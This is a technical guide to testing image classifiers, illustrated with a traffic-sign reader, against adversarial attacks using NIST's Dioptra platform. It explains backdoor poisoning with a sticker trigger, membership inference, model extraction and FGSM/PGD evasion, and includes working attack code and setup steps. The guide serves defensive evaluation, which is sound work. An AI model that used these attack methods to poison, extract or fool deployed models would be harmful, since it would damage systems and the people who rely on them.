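Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test photographs show speed limit signs. The tester adds the sticker to the other 900, and the poisoned model classifies 855 of them as speed limit signs, a trigger success rate of 95%. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 96% for a copy trained on untampered data, so a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would accept the poisoned model.

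The tester should also run the clean copy of the model on the stickered photographs. If it classifies 18 of the 900 (2%) as speed limits, those errors come from the sticker covering part of the sign, not from the poisoning.

### Privacy attacks

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It matters most when membership itself is sensitive, for example when the data come from patients with a rare disease. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model is often more confident about them than about new ones, and the simplest version of the attack relies on this difference.

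A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct label. A photograph that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, and one that it labels correctly with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51. An attacker who uses a threshold of 0.1 guesses that the first was in the training set and the second wasn't. Versions of the attack that need more computation train "shadow" models on similar data to learn how losses differ between members and non-members of the training set.

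A tester can score the attack by running it on 1,000 photographs from the training set and 1,000 that the model has never seen. If the attack flags 700 of the first group and 400 of the second as training photographs, its true positive rate is 70% and its false positive rate is 40%. Overall, it is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The tester should also score the attack with a threshold strict enough that it flags very few unseen photographs, because even a few nearly certain identifications can do harm.

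In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the model's answers to queries. The small classifier can be copied without training, because the four queries that estimated its gradient also reveal all three of its weights. Hamin and colleagues write that exact extraction is impossible in general, but that a copy can still perform about as well as the original.

The usual measure of extraction is agreement, the share of test photographs that the copy and the original label the same way, including those both get wrong. The tester should report it with the number of queries, since 90% agreement is much more worrying after 2,000 queries than after two million. The attacker can also practise white-box attacks on the copy, so making extraction harder also makes evasion harder.

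### Defences and where they act

Data sanitisation takes place before training, adversarial training during it, and input preprocessing when the finished model is in use. When a defence is used determines which attacks it can stop and who can apply it. A buyer who has only the finished model can add preprocessing but has to ask the developer to do the other two.

**Data sanitisation** means finding and removing poisoned examples. One method trains the model with and without an example and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy. Others look for outliers, such as stop signs that the model represents internally in an unusual way. These methods work better when much of the data is poisoned, and a careful attacker can poison too little for them to detect. They can also remove rare but genuine photographs, such as signs covered in snow, so the tester should measure clean accuracy on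 such photographs separately.

**Adversarial training** means attacking the model while it trains. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked photographs with their correct labels. In symbols, with θ for the weights, δ for the change to the photograph and y for the correct label:

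minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within ε ]

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit reader on clean and FGSM-attacked images, weighted equally. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same size, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. So the network has to train on the damaging changes rather than on random noise.

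Training against a weak attack doesn't necessarily protect a model against a stronger one. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that models trained on single-step attacks weren't robust to iterative white-box attacks. Training with PGD protected models much better, but with seven PGD steps per batch, the program computes gradients about eight times as often as in ordinary training. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* reports that Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps and networks ten times larger.

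In slides for the car industry, NIST (2023) called adversarial training the most robust approach, though it takes a lot of resources. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training a model against faint noise doesn't expose it to patches, so a test should include a type of attack that the developer didn't use in training.

**Input preprocessing** changes the photograph before it reaches the model, to remove whatever the attacker added. One method reduces the number of brightness levels. If the small classifier first rounds its inputs to the nearest of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the original values (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) and the attacked values (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) both become (⅓, ⅔, ⅓). The score is about 0.17 in both cases, and the label stays "stop".

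The classifier is still vulnerable. If the attacker lowers input 1 from 0.3 to 0.16, the defence rounds it to 0 and the score falls to −0.5. Rounding raises the smallest successful ε from about 0.06 to about 0.13, a useful but limited improvement.

Rounding can also make a model look safer than it is. Tiny changes in the input usually don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard FGSM or PGD attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this problem by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explains. A tester who includes a preprocessing defence has to include an attack adapted to it, or the result will be very weak evidence of how well the defence works.

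### The size of the test grid

Five attacks, four defences, three architectures and two datasets give the 120 combinations counted in the first section. NIST calls this kind of growth a "combinatorial explosion". For the sign reader, the attacks could be FGSM, PGD, the patch, label flipping and a backdoor. The four defence options could be no defence, adversarial training, preprocessing and sanitisation. The test needs the no-defence option as a baseline for measuring how much each defence helps.

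Each attack also has a strength, set by ε for noise attacks, the size of the patch for patch attacks, and the share of poisoned photographs for poisoning attacks. Each run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training and in the attack. Running 120 combinations at five strengths with three seeds requires 1,800 jobs. At 20 minutes each, they take 600 hours on one worker, or 300 hours on two, which is twelve and a half days of continuous running.

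If the budget allows, adding workers shortens the wait without losing any results. Otherwise, the tester has to cut the grid. The table shows the effect of each cut made on its own.

| Cut | Jobs left | Hours on two workers | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out unlikely pairings of attack and defence | 1,170 | 195 | Unexpected side effects of a defence |
| Drop FGSM and keep PGD | 1,440 | 240 | A cheap check that PGD works properly |
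| Two strengths instead of five | 720 | 120 | The strength at which the model starts to fail |
| One seed instead of three | 600 | 100 | An idea of how much the result depends on luck |
| One architecture instead of three | 600 | 100 | Evidence that the defence works on other designs |
| One dataset instead of two | 900 | 150 | Evidence that the result holds for other photographs |

It is usually best to start by dropping the pairings in which the defence isn't meant for the attack. Sanitising the training data won't do much against a patch on a sign, and adversarial training isn't designed to stop label flipping. If the tester tries the three evasion attacks against no defence, adversarial training and preprocessing, and the two poisoning attacks against no defence and sanitisation, 13 of the 20 pairings remain. The smaller test could miss cases where a defence against one attack makes another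 easier. Sanitisation could, for example, remove the odd-looking stop signs that helped the model cope with dirt and stickers.

FGSM adds little information about the model beyond PGD, since PGD should do at least as much damage. A few FGSM jobs are still worth keeping as a check on PGD, because if FGSM does more damage, the tester has probably set up PGD wrongly.

Testing fewer attack strengths can hide a sharp drop in accuracy. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) is a tutorial that uses FGSM to attack a model that reads digits. The model's accuracy is 98.7% without an attack, 96.3% at ε = 0.05, 90.6% at 0.1, 77.9% at 0.15, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. A tester who drew a straight line between the results at 0.05 and 0.3 would expect about 64% at 0.15, which is almost 14 points too low. The whole tutorial takes about two and a half minutes to run, so testing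 fewer strengths isn't worth it for a small model.

How much the random seed affects results varies from test to test. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same network with five seeds and got an error rate of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. That difference would rarely matter to a buyer, but it is more than half the size of the gain from 0.94% to 0.84% that they reported for adversarial training in an earlier setup. If two defences score within a point of each other, testing with a single seed isn't enough to tell which is better.

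Testers can also save time by reusing attacked inputs. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested fifteen network intrusion detection models against eight attacks. Alatawi made the attacked samples on a single substitute model and tried them on the others, which takes eight sets of samples instead of the 120 needed to attack every model directly. The best defence cut the average share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%. That result applies to attackers who work through a substitute, and someone who attacked the defended model directly might do much better.

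Most teams will do best with two rounds. In the first, the tester runs the 13 pairings on all three architectures, with one dataset, two strengths and one seed. That is 78 jobs, or 13 hours on two workers. For the second round, the tester keeps one architecture, the better of the two evasion defences, sanitisation and "none". The tester then runs the ten remaining pairings on both datasets, with five strengths and three new seeds, which takes 300 jobs, or 50 hours.

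Together the two rounds take 63 hours instead of 300. However, a good defence may do badly in the first round by chance and be dropped before the second. The winner may also have done well partly by luck, so the second round needs new seeds, and only its figures belong in the final result.

### Metrics for the gravest risks

The tester should choose the metrics before running the first job, to avoid picking whichever one makes the results look best. NIST's advice to start with the most serious risks helps with this choice. For the sign reader, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is far more dangerous than mistaking a limit of 50 for one of 60, but overall accuracy counts each as one error.

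Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacked photographs show stop signs, and the model misclassifies 30 of those 50 but no others. Its accuracy under the attack is 97%, although it misses most of the stop signs. Its recall for stop signs, the share of them it recognises, is 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's recall, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With "stop" and "not stop" as the two classes, it is (40% + 100%) / 2, or 70%.

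Reporting results separately for each class also helps when testing adversarial patches. The patch in HEART's guide had no effect on pictures of buildings but made the model label other things as buildings. A test set of mostly buildings would have made the patch look harmless.

Many papers report an attack success rate, but they don't all define it the same way. Alatawi defines it as the share of attacked malicious samples that the model classifies as normal traffic. For a classifier with many labels, testers often count only photographs that the model got right before the attack. In the first section's example, the sign reader got 960 of 1,000 photographs right without the patch and 410 with it. If the patch didn't correct any mistakes by accident, it succeeded on 550 of 960, or 57%. Dividing the 590 errors by 1,000 photographs gives 59%, but that figure includes 40 mistakes that the model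 made without any attack. The plan should specify which photographs to include when calculating the rate.

For each serious risk, the plan should also name a result that would change the decision. A buyer might require at least 95% recall on stop signs under every patch that covers up to a tenth of the sign. People who know the car and its other safeguards have to set that threshold, and they should agree on it before they see any scores.

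### Whether the system needs machine learning

Nextgov mentions NIST's last question only briefly, but asking it can save more work than any cut to the grid, so it makes sense to ask it as soon as the threats are written down. A car that drives only on a closed site with twenty fixed signs could read the speed limits from a stored map, which stickers on the signs would not affect. Somebody would have to keep the map up to date and protect it from tampering, but engineers have much more experience securing files than neural networks.

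On public roads, the car can't rely on a map alone, because road crews put up temporary signs that no map contains. It could still use the map as a check and slow down when the camera's reading differs from the map. In that case, the tester should attack the combined system as well as the model, because a patch that fools the camera matters less if the car still stops.

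## Setting up the platform and running an experiment

Dioptra is a group of small programs. Each runs in its own container, which holds the program and the libraries it needs, and Docker runs the containers. All the programs can run on one laptop, or an organisation can spread them over several machines. NIST's *Architecture Overview* explains that spreading them out lets the attacks run on machines with graphics processors (GPUs), whereas a laptop limits the amount of computation.

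### The path of a job

A tester who wants to attack the sign reader with ε = 0.1 submits a job, which takes this route:

1. The tester fills in a form on Dioptra's web page or runs a script that uses its Python client.
2. A web server called nginx receives the request and passes it to the API (application programming interface), the program that handles all requests from users.
3. The API puts the job on a queue in Redis, a fast data store that programs often use to pass messages to each other.
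4. A worker that watches this queue takes the job and runs its plugin tasks.
5. The worker records the metrics and sends any artifacts to storage.
6. The tester opens the job on the web page, or fetches it with the client, and reads the log and the results.

Dioptra stores data in a Postgres database and MinIO, a file storage service. It also includes an MLflow tracking service, which probably logs each run's settings, metrics and files, although NIST's architecture overview doesn't mention it.

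According to NIST's *Custom Worker Template Reference*, a worker container's start-up script waits for Redis, MinIO, the database and the API before it starts the process that runs jobs. If one of these fails to start, the container can be running while its jobs stay in the queue.

### Installing version 1.1.0

The host machine needs Docker Engine, Docker Compose (which starts several containers together) and Python 3.11 or later. It also needs cruft, a Python package that creates a folder of configuration files from a template. These steps follow NIST's *Download the Container Images* and NIST's *Prepare Your Deployment*:

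1. Download the images, the files from which Docker starts containers. Dioptra needs three core images (`nginx`, `restapi` and `mlflow-tracking`) and at least one worker image, all with the tag 1.1.0.
2. Check the signatures on the images with a tool called cosign. NIST recommends this step but doesn't require it. If a check fails, download the image again and don't use the old copy.
3. Run `cruft create` on the deployment template in NIST's GitHub repository. Choose the branch `main`, which matches the released images.
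4. Answer the prompts. Most defaults are fine, but the default server name is a placeholder, and an installation on one's own machine needs an underscore there instead. The folder for datasets is empty by default, so enter the folder that holds the test photographs.
5. In the new folder, run `./init-deployment.sh --branch main`. The script generates passwords, prepares the storage and adds Dioptra's built-in plugins.
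6. Start everything with `docker compose up -d`, then run `docker compose ps` to check that all the services are up. The web page is now available in a browser at `localhost`.

Workers access the datasets folder at `/dioptra/data`, whatever its name on the host machine. A job will fail with Python's "file not found" error if it looks for the photographs under their usual path on the host, or if the tester skipped setting up the datasets folder.

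The tester can still add the folder after installation. NIST's *Use Docker Compose Override Files* advises against editing the main configuration file, because a later update may regenerate it. Changes belong in a separate file, `docker-compose.override.yml`, and take effect after a restart. Adding `:ro` to the end of the folder's entry makes the folder read-only, so no job can alter the test photographs.

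Before the first job, the tester still has to sign up for an account on the web page and then create a queue. For the sign reader, which runs on the PyTorch library, the queue must have the same name as the worker, `pytorch-cpu`. The names for TensorFlow, the other common library, are easier to get wrong because the image is called `tensorflow2-cpu` but the worker and its queue are called `tensorflow-cpu`.

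### Workers and hardware

A default installation has two workers that run on CPUs, one with PyTorch and the other with TensorFlow. NIST's *Queues and Workers* lists ART as part of both, so a tester can use ART's attacks without installing anything else. Each worker takes jobs from one queue, but several workers can share a queue, so a team can add workers to handle a large grid of jobs.

NIST's guides to downloading the images and preparing a deployment don't specify a minimum processor or amount of memory, or name a machine used to test version 1.1.0. As a rough guide to disk space, the core images and both CPU workers in a sample listing for version 1.0.0 add up to about 9.9 GB, before any datasets or results. Before buying a server, it would help a team to time a few of its own jobs on a machine it already has.

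A CPU is enough for FGSM on 1,000 small photographs, because the attack needs only one gradient per photograph. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps needs 40 gradients per photograph, and adversarial training repeats such an attack throughout training. For jobs like these, a GPU can cut the running time from days to hours. NIST supplies GPU versions of both workers, but the host needs a graphics card that supports CUDA, Nvidia's system for computing on GPUs. It also needs the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, according to NIST's *Build the Container Images*. On a machine with several cards, the override file can assign a specific card to each worker.

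A test that needs Python packages missing from the default workers requires a custom worker. NIST provides a template, and the tester lists the packages in its `requirements.txt` file. The list must include `dioptra-platform`, which lets the worker communicate with the rest of Dioptra. The tester then builds an image from the template, adds it to the installation and creates a queue with a matching name.

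A missing package is a common reason to build a custom worker, but the problem doesn't show up until a job runs and Python raises a `ModuleNotFoundError`, which should appear in the job's log. A PyTorch test sent to the TensorFlow worker will fail in the same way, so checking the job's queue first can prevent building a worker that isn't needed.

### Writing the test in Python

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as primarily a platform for running custom code, which has to be written in Python. A model written in another language can be tested only if Python can load or call it. Users also have to supply the attack, which they can take from a library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

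In this example, a buyer wants to know how the sign reader's accuracy changes under FGSM at ε = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The vendor has given the buyer the model in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a network's design along with its weights. The 1,000 test photographs are in one file with their labels. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole set takes up about 12 MB and the worker can process it all at once. The worker would have to process larger photographs in batches.

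The illustrative code below uses Dioptra's documented syntax but isn't one of NIST's examples. Testers will probably need to adapt it to their model.

```python
import structlog
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from dioptra import pyplugs

LOGGER = structlog.get_logger()

@pyplugs.register
def load_data(path: str):
    data = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
    return data["images"], data["labels"]

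@pyplugs.register
def load_model(path: str):
    return torch.jit.load(path, map_location="cpu").eval()

@pyplugs.register
def fgsm(model, images, labels, epsilon: float):
    x = images.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), labels)
    gradient = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0]
    return (x + epsilon * gradient.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()

@pyplugs.register
def evaluate(model, images, labels) -> float:
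    with torch.no_grad():
        guesses = model(images).argmax(dim=1)
    accuracy = (guesses == labels).float().mean().item()
    LOGGER.info(f"Accuracy: {accuracy:.3f}")
    return accuracy
```

The line `@pyplugs.register` above each function marks it as a plugin task. The functions are otherwise ordinary Python, so the tester can try them out on a laptop before running them in Dioptra.

The function `load_data` returns the photographs and their labels, and `load_model` returns the network. In `fgsm`, the first three lines compute how each pixel affects the loss, and the last line applies the formula from the previous section and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss function takes the network's raw scores, so this code needs a small change if the model outputs probabilities. The function `evaluate` counts how many labels the model gets right and writes the fraction correct to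 the job's log.

The call to `images.clone()` makes `fgsm` work on a copy of the photographs. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* assumes that tasks never alter their inputs, but Dioptra can't enforce this. If `fgsm` changed the original photographs, any later task meant to use them might receive the attacked versions instead, without an error message.

### Registering the tasks and their types

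The tester next creates a plugin, which is a named folder of Python files, and adds the code to it on the web page or with the client. Each task then needs an entry that lists its inputs and outputs with their types. Dioptra has built-in types for text, integers, other numbers, true-or-false values and the null value, and one called `any`. Users define any other types they need, the simplest of which consist only of a name.

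| Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| `load_data` | `path`: string | `images`: clean_images; `labels`: sign_labels |
| `load_model` | `path`: string | `model`: network |
| `fgsm` | `model`: network; `images`: clean_images; `labels`: sign_labels; `epsilon`: number | `attacked`: attacked_images |
| `evaluate` | `model`: network; `images`: attacked_images; `labels`: sign_labels | `accuracy`: number |

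Clean photographs, attacked photographs and labels are all PyTorch tensors in Python, so giving them three different type names lets Dioptra catch mistakes that Python would miss. The worst mistake in this test would be to evaluate the clean photographs instead of the attacked ones, because the model would then score 96% at every ε and look perfectly robust. With the types in the table, Dioptra flags that mistake before the job runs. If the tester had given both sets of photographs the type `images`, the test would run and give a false result.

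Giving everything the type `any` saves time, but the type check then catches nothing because an input of type `any` accepts every value. Using `any` for only some of the types can cause errors in working code, because Dioptra doesn't accept an `any` output where the next task requires a specific type. For example, a tester who leaves the output of `load_model` as `any` but declares the input of `fgsm` as `network` will get a type mismatch even though the code is fine.

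The type check compares only the declarations, not the data. When a function returns two values, Dioptra matches them to the registered outputs by position. If `load_data` returned the labels first, Dioptra would store them under the name `images` and the type check would still pass. In this test, the model would then probably stop with an error about the shape of its input, but two outputs of the same shape could be swapped without any warning.

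The registered name of each input has to match the name in the Python function exactly, according to NIST's *Plugins*. If the tester registers `eps` for an argument that the function calls `epsilon`, Python will normally stop with an error about an unexpected argument.

The same NIST page has an example of registering tasks from a script. The example passes the code and the list of tasks as `content` and `tasks`, but these arguments are named `contents` and `function_tasks` in the definition just above it. The definition is more likely to be right, so a script copied from the example will probably fail until the tester changes both names.

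### The task graph

An entrypoint needs a task graph, a short text that lists the steps of the test and connects the output of one to the input of another. The text is in YAML, a plain format in which indentation shows what belongs together. For the sign reader, it looks like this:

```yaml
data:
  load_data:
    path: $data_path
network:
  load_model:
    path: $model_path
attacked:
  fgsm:
    model: $network
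    images: $data.images
    labels: $data.labels
    epsilon: $epsilon
score:
  evaluate:
    model: $network
    images: $attacked
    labels: $data.labels
```

`data:` names a step, and Dioptra keeps the step's output under that name. The next line, `load_data:`, names the task to run. `path: $data_path` gives the task its input, the location of the photographs. Because of the dollar sign, Dioptra looks up the value of `data_path`. Without it, the task would receive the literal text "data_path" and look for a file of that name. The type check can't catch this mistake, because the location and the literal text are both strings.

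The `network` step loads the model in the same way, from the location in `model_path`.

In the `attacked` step, `fgsm:` selects the attack, and `model: $network` passes it the loaded model. The next two lines use `$data.images` for the photographs and `$data.labels` for their labels, because `load_data` has two outputs and each reference must name one. The line `epsilon: $epsilon` passes the attack strength chosen for the job.

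The `score` step runs `evaluate` on the same model and labels, but with `$attacked`, the altered photographs, as its images.

Three of these references, `$data_path`, `$model_path` and `$epsilon`, point to the entrypoint's parameters rather than to steps. Parameters are values that can differ from job to job. The tester declares them alongside the graph, with the two paths as strings and ε as a number, and can give each a default. If both paths have defaults, whoever submits a job only needs to supply ε.

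When the full description of an experiment is written as text, a numeric parameter such as ε is declared with `type: number` on its own indented line under `epsilon:`. Dioptra takes whatever follows the colon after a parameter's name as its default value, so `epsilon: number` sets ε to the word "number", which the type check then rejects as an input to `fgsm`.

The steps can be in any order in the file, because Dioptra determines the running order from the references between them. It can't do this for a step whose output no other step uses, such as one that sets the random seed, which has to run before any step that makes random choices. NIST's *Task Graph* adds a line such as `dependencies: [rng]` to every step that has to wait for the step called `rng`. This FGSM test makes no random choices, but an attack that begins at a random point would need the line.

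Dioptra checks all the types in the graph before it runs a job. NIST's *Entrypoints* indicates that this check will flag the mismatch if the tester mistakenly writes `images: $data.labels` in the `attacked` step. The tester can then correct that line before the job uses any computing time.

### Saving the attacked images

When the job ends, the attacked photographs disappear from the worker's memory unless the entrypoint saves them. They are worth keeping because a person can look at them to see whether the signs are still readable, and a later job can test them on another vendor's model.

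In Dioptra, an entrypoint's task graph handles the computation, and a second graph, the artifact task graph, lists which outputs to save and which artifact task saves each one. An artifact task is a small Python class with three functions that write an object to a file, read it back, and describe any extra settings. For the attacked photographs, writing and reading take about one line of PyTorch each. NIST advises keeping artifact tasks in a separate file from ordinary tasks.

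A saved artifact can then be the input of another job. For example, an entrypoint that tests whether the attack transfers to a second model could leave out the `fgsm` step and take the saved photographs as an artifact parameter. Dioptra loads them into memory when the job starts. A poisoning test can use the same feature to train a model in one job and attack it in another.

Saved images can fill a disk quickly. The four jobs in this example produce about 49 MB in total. With photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each job would save about 600 MB, and a grid of 300 jobs would need about 180 GB. To save space, a tester with a large grid might save the attacked images for only one seed at each attack strength.

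### Running the four jobs

The tester attaches the queue `pytorch-cpu` to the entrypoint, creates an experiment with a name such as "Sign reader, FGSM", and adds the entrypoint to it. A job then needs only a queue and a value for ε. Four jobs are easy to submit by hand on the web page, but for the hundreds in a full grid, a loop in the Python client is faster and avoids typing errors.

If a job stays "Queued", the problem is probably with the queue or the worker. NIST's *Running Hello World* advises checking that the queue's name exactly matches the one in the worker's configuration. Dioptra apparently lets users create a queue that has no worker, so a misspelt name leaves the job waiting indefinitely without an error. If the name is right, `docker compose ps` shows whether the worker and the services it depends on are running.

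A wait can also be harmless. If the queue has a single worker, one of the four jobs will typically run while the other three wait. The tester should look for a fault only if no job on that queue is running.

Once a job finishes, the tester opens it and finds the accuracy in the Logs tab. This is fine for four jobs, but reading hundreds of logs would be tedious. Dioptra can also record a number as a metric attached to a step of a job, and NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* has a separate guide on logging metrics.

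The table shows what the results might look like, using invented figures for the sign reader. For comparison, it also includes the published results of Inkawhich's FGSM tutorial, described in the previous section, which didn't use Dioptra but covers the same four values of ε.

| ε | Sign reader (invented) | Inkawhich's digit reader (published) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 96.3% |
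| 0.1 | 52% | 90.6% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 55.8% |

Before testing the sign reader, a tester can check the code and set-up against the published figures by adapting the two loading functions to Inkawhich's model and data and running the same four jobs. The results should be close to those in the right-hand column, but they may not match exactly because the tutorial skips images that the model already gets wrong, while the `fgsm` function above attacks every image. A large difference points to a mistake, which is much easier to find when the correct results are known.

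The job at ε = 0 is a similar check on the sign reader itself. The photographs go through the attack code but should come out unchanged, so the accuracy should equal the 96% that the buyer measured without an attack. If it is 60% instead, one likely reason is that the model expects pixel values on a different scale, for example from −1 to 1. The attack code forces every value into the range from 0 to 1, which damages the photographs even when ε is 0. The other three results would also be too low, and the buyer would blame the model for a fault in the test.

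If the accuracy stays at 96% for all four jobs, the tester should check the test setup before concluding that the model is robust. The attack may not be receiving the intended strength, for instance because someone typed a fixed 0 into the task graph instead of `$epsilon`. The tester can check this quickly by opening a saved image from the job at ε = 0.2, because changes of that size are easy to see.

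To try a stronger attack, such as projected gradient descent, the tester writes a function `pgd` with the same input and output types, registers it, and changes `fgsm:` to `pgd:` in the task graph. The step size and number of steps become two more parameters. The functions that load the data, load the model, and measure accuracy stay the same, so any difference between the results comes from the attack.

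### Security on a shared installation

NIST still lists access controls as "coming soon" in version 1.1.0, so a login doesn't restrict what users can do. Dioptra is meant to manage access through groups, so that members of one group can't see another group's work. So far there is only one group, called public, and nobody can create another. Every user has full permissions on the public group, according to NIST's *Groups*.

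On a shared installation, each user can therefore read and change everyone else's plugins, entrypoints and experiments. A colleague who edits `evaluate` for a different project could change how the next sign-reader test counts correct answers.

New users register themselves on a sign-up form, so anyone who can reach the web page can probably create an account. Users with an account can submit Python code, which the workers will run. That code can read the datasets folder and may also be able to reach stored artifacts, since workers connect to the storage service. If a Dioptra page is on the open internet, an outsider might easily steal a vendor's model or use the server for other purposes.

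Users can log in to Dioptra only with a password, according to NIST's *Users and Groups*, so an organisation can't add a second factor, such as a code from a phone, within Dioptra itself. Encrypting the connection is optional. Without encryption, passwords and results cross the network in readable form, which matters on an office network but not on a single laptop.

NIST also advertises that organisations can deploy Dioptra in a "multi-tenant" environment, where users share and reuse components. In version 1.1.0, tenants can see each other's data, although the term often implies that they can't. It is safer to treat an installation as a workspace for one team whose members trust each other.

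A team that works with confidential models should keep the server on a private network, turn on encryption and make the datasets folder read-only. If it works for several clients, it should give each client's models a separate installation with separate storage. This takes more disk space and maintenance, but the installations can start from the same images, and the team can copy its plugins between them.

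## Repeating a test and checking someone else's

Suppose a developer reports that its sign reader gets 62% of attacked photographs right, and an auditor wants to check the figure. The auditor could rerun the developer's code on the same photographs, try to get the same figure on a different machine, or test whether the model does about as well on photographs from another city. Each of these checks something different, though people call them all "repeating the test".

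### Three ways to repeat a result

**Rerunning** means running the same code on the same data with the same settings. If this gives the reported figure, that figure came from the code and wasn't a typing error. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, such as scoring the clean photographs instead of the attacked ones.

Here, **reproducing** a result means getting it again on another machine. The second machine needs the same software versions and files. A match shows that the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to the first computer.

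**Replicating** a finding means testing it with a new dataset or model. If adversarial training made a sign reader more robust on German signs, a researcher might replicate the finding by adversarially training a model on Japanese signs and attacking it. The figures will differ, but adversarial training should still make the model more robust.

*Design of a Scientific Data Analysis Support Platform*, a paper on software for managing experiments, divides the subject differently, using a 2018 scheme by Gundersen and Kjensmo. The first level, "experiment reproducibility", is what this section calls rerunning. At the second, somebody writes new code for the same data, which can expose bugs that a rerun would repeat. At the third, both the code and the data are new. The original researchers do the most work for a rerun, because they have to document and publish everything, and the second team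 does the most at the third level. Since the terms vary, a test report should list what the second tester kept the same.

Dioptra is designed mainly for rerunning tests. NIST lists "Reproducible" first among the properties that Dioptra "strives for", and attributes it to automatic snapshots. Containers and resource import help a tester reproduce a result on another machine. To replicate a result with new photographs, the tester can change one parameter of an existing entrypoint, but somebody still has to collect and label the photographs.

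### What Dioptra records about a job

A snapshot is a specific version of a resource at one point in time. NIST's *Dioptra Components* gives experiments, plugins, entrypoints and artifacts as examples of resources. For a job that attacks the sign reader at ε = 0.1, the record builds up in this order:

1. Dioptra already holds versions of the plugin, the entrypoint and the experiment, from when the tester created or last changed them.
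2. When the tester submits the job, Dioptra stores its parameter values, here ε and the two file paths. If the job uses a saved artifact as an input, Dioptra reads it from a snapshot of that artifact.
3. While the job runs, the worker adds log messages and metrics. Each metric has a time and a step number, so a tester can follow how it changes during training.
4. Dioptra links each saved artifact to the job and to a snapshot of the plugin that saved it. The artifact therefore still loads after somebody edits the plugin, according to NIST's *Artifacts*.
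5. The experiment lists the job along with all the others run in it.

NIST's component reference doesn't specify which versions a finished job points to. NIST says snapshots allow others to reproduce experiments, so the job most likely keeps links to the entrypoint and queue as they were at submission, and the entrypoint links to the right version of each plugin. A team can test this in a few minutes by running a job, changing the message that `evaluate` writes to the log, and checking whether the job's record still leads to the old code.

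The tester can export most of the record with the Python client. This example uses functions from NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs*:

```python
record = {
    "job": client.jobs.get_by_id(job_id),
    "parameters": client.jobs.get_parameters(job_id),
    "artifact_inputs": client.jobs.get_artifact_parameters(job_id),
    "metrics": client.jobs.get_metrics_by_id(job_id),
    "log": client.jobs.get_logs_by_id(job_id, page_length=500),
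    "mlflow_run": client.jobs.get_mlflow_run_id(job_id),
}
```

The client fetches only ten log messages unless `page_length` is set higher, and the accuracy may be in a later one. The client's `jobs.snapshots` function returns versions of the job's own entry, not the code that the job ran.

### Rerunning the job from its record

None of the client's job functions reruns a finished job, so a colleague repeating a test on the same installation opens the old job, notes its queue and parameter values, and submits a new job with the same values. If someone has edited the entrypoint or a plugin since the old job ran, the new job will probably not use the old version. The colleague should then copy the old code and task graph from the snapshots of the originals into a new plugin and entrypoint, give them new names, and run those.

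An auditor with a separate installation needs the code first. Dioptra can import plugins, entrypoints and types from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, or from an uploaded archive or folder. NIST's *Import Resources* explains that the user can add a branch, tag or commit to the repository's address. A commit is the best choice because its contents never change, whereas a branch such as `main` moves with every update. The steps are:

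1. The developer keeps the plugin files, the entrypoint and a configuration file (`dioptra.toml`) in a repository, and names the commit in the test report.
2. The auditor imports that commit. Dioptra returns the commit's ID, which should match the one in the report.
3. The auditor gets the photographs and the model file from the developer and puts them in the datasets folder.
4. The auditor creates a queue and an experiment, because the import doesn't cover them, and submits a job with the developer's parameter values.

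If the code is confidential, the developer can send an archive instead. Dioptra then returns the archive's SHA-256 hash, a long number computed from its contents that changes if any character changes. Both sides should use the same archive file, because packing the same folder twice can produce different hashes.

When an imported resource has the same name as an existing one, the import fails by default. The alternatives are "update", which changes the existing resource, and "overwrite", which deletes it and creates a new one. An auditor who chooses "overwrite" could delete the code behind an earlier audit, so it is safer to start each audit on a fresh installation.

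### What the record may leave open

Dioptra takes snapshots of its own resources, but a test result also depends on things outside them. NIST's pages on components, jobs and artifacts don't mention holding any of the five sources of variation below constant. The design suggests that Dioptra's record doesn't control them, so the tester should do so by hand.

**Random seeds.** An attack that starts from a random point gives slightly different photographs on each run unless the code sets a seed. Dioptra can record the seed only if it is part of the test, so the tester should declare it as an entrypoint parameter. The task that sets the seed should do so for every random number generator in use. PyTorch, NumPy and Python each have their own, and a library's attack may use NumPy's even when the model runs in PyTorch. The same seed can also produce different numbers in another version of PyTorch,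 or on a GPU instead of a CPU.

**GPU operations.** Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies from run to run.

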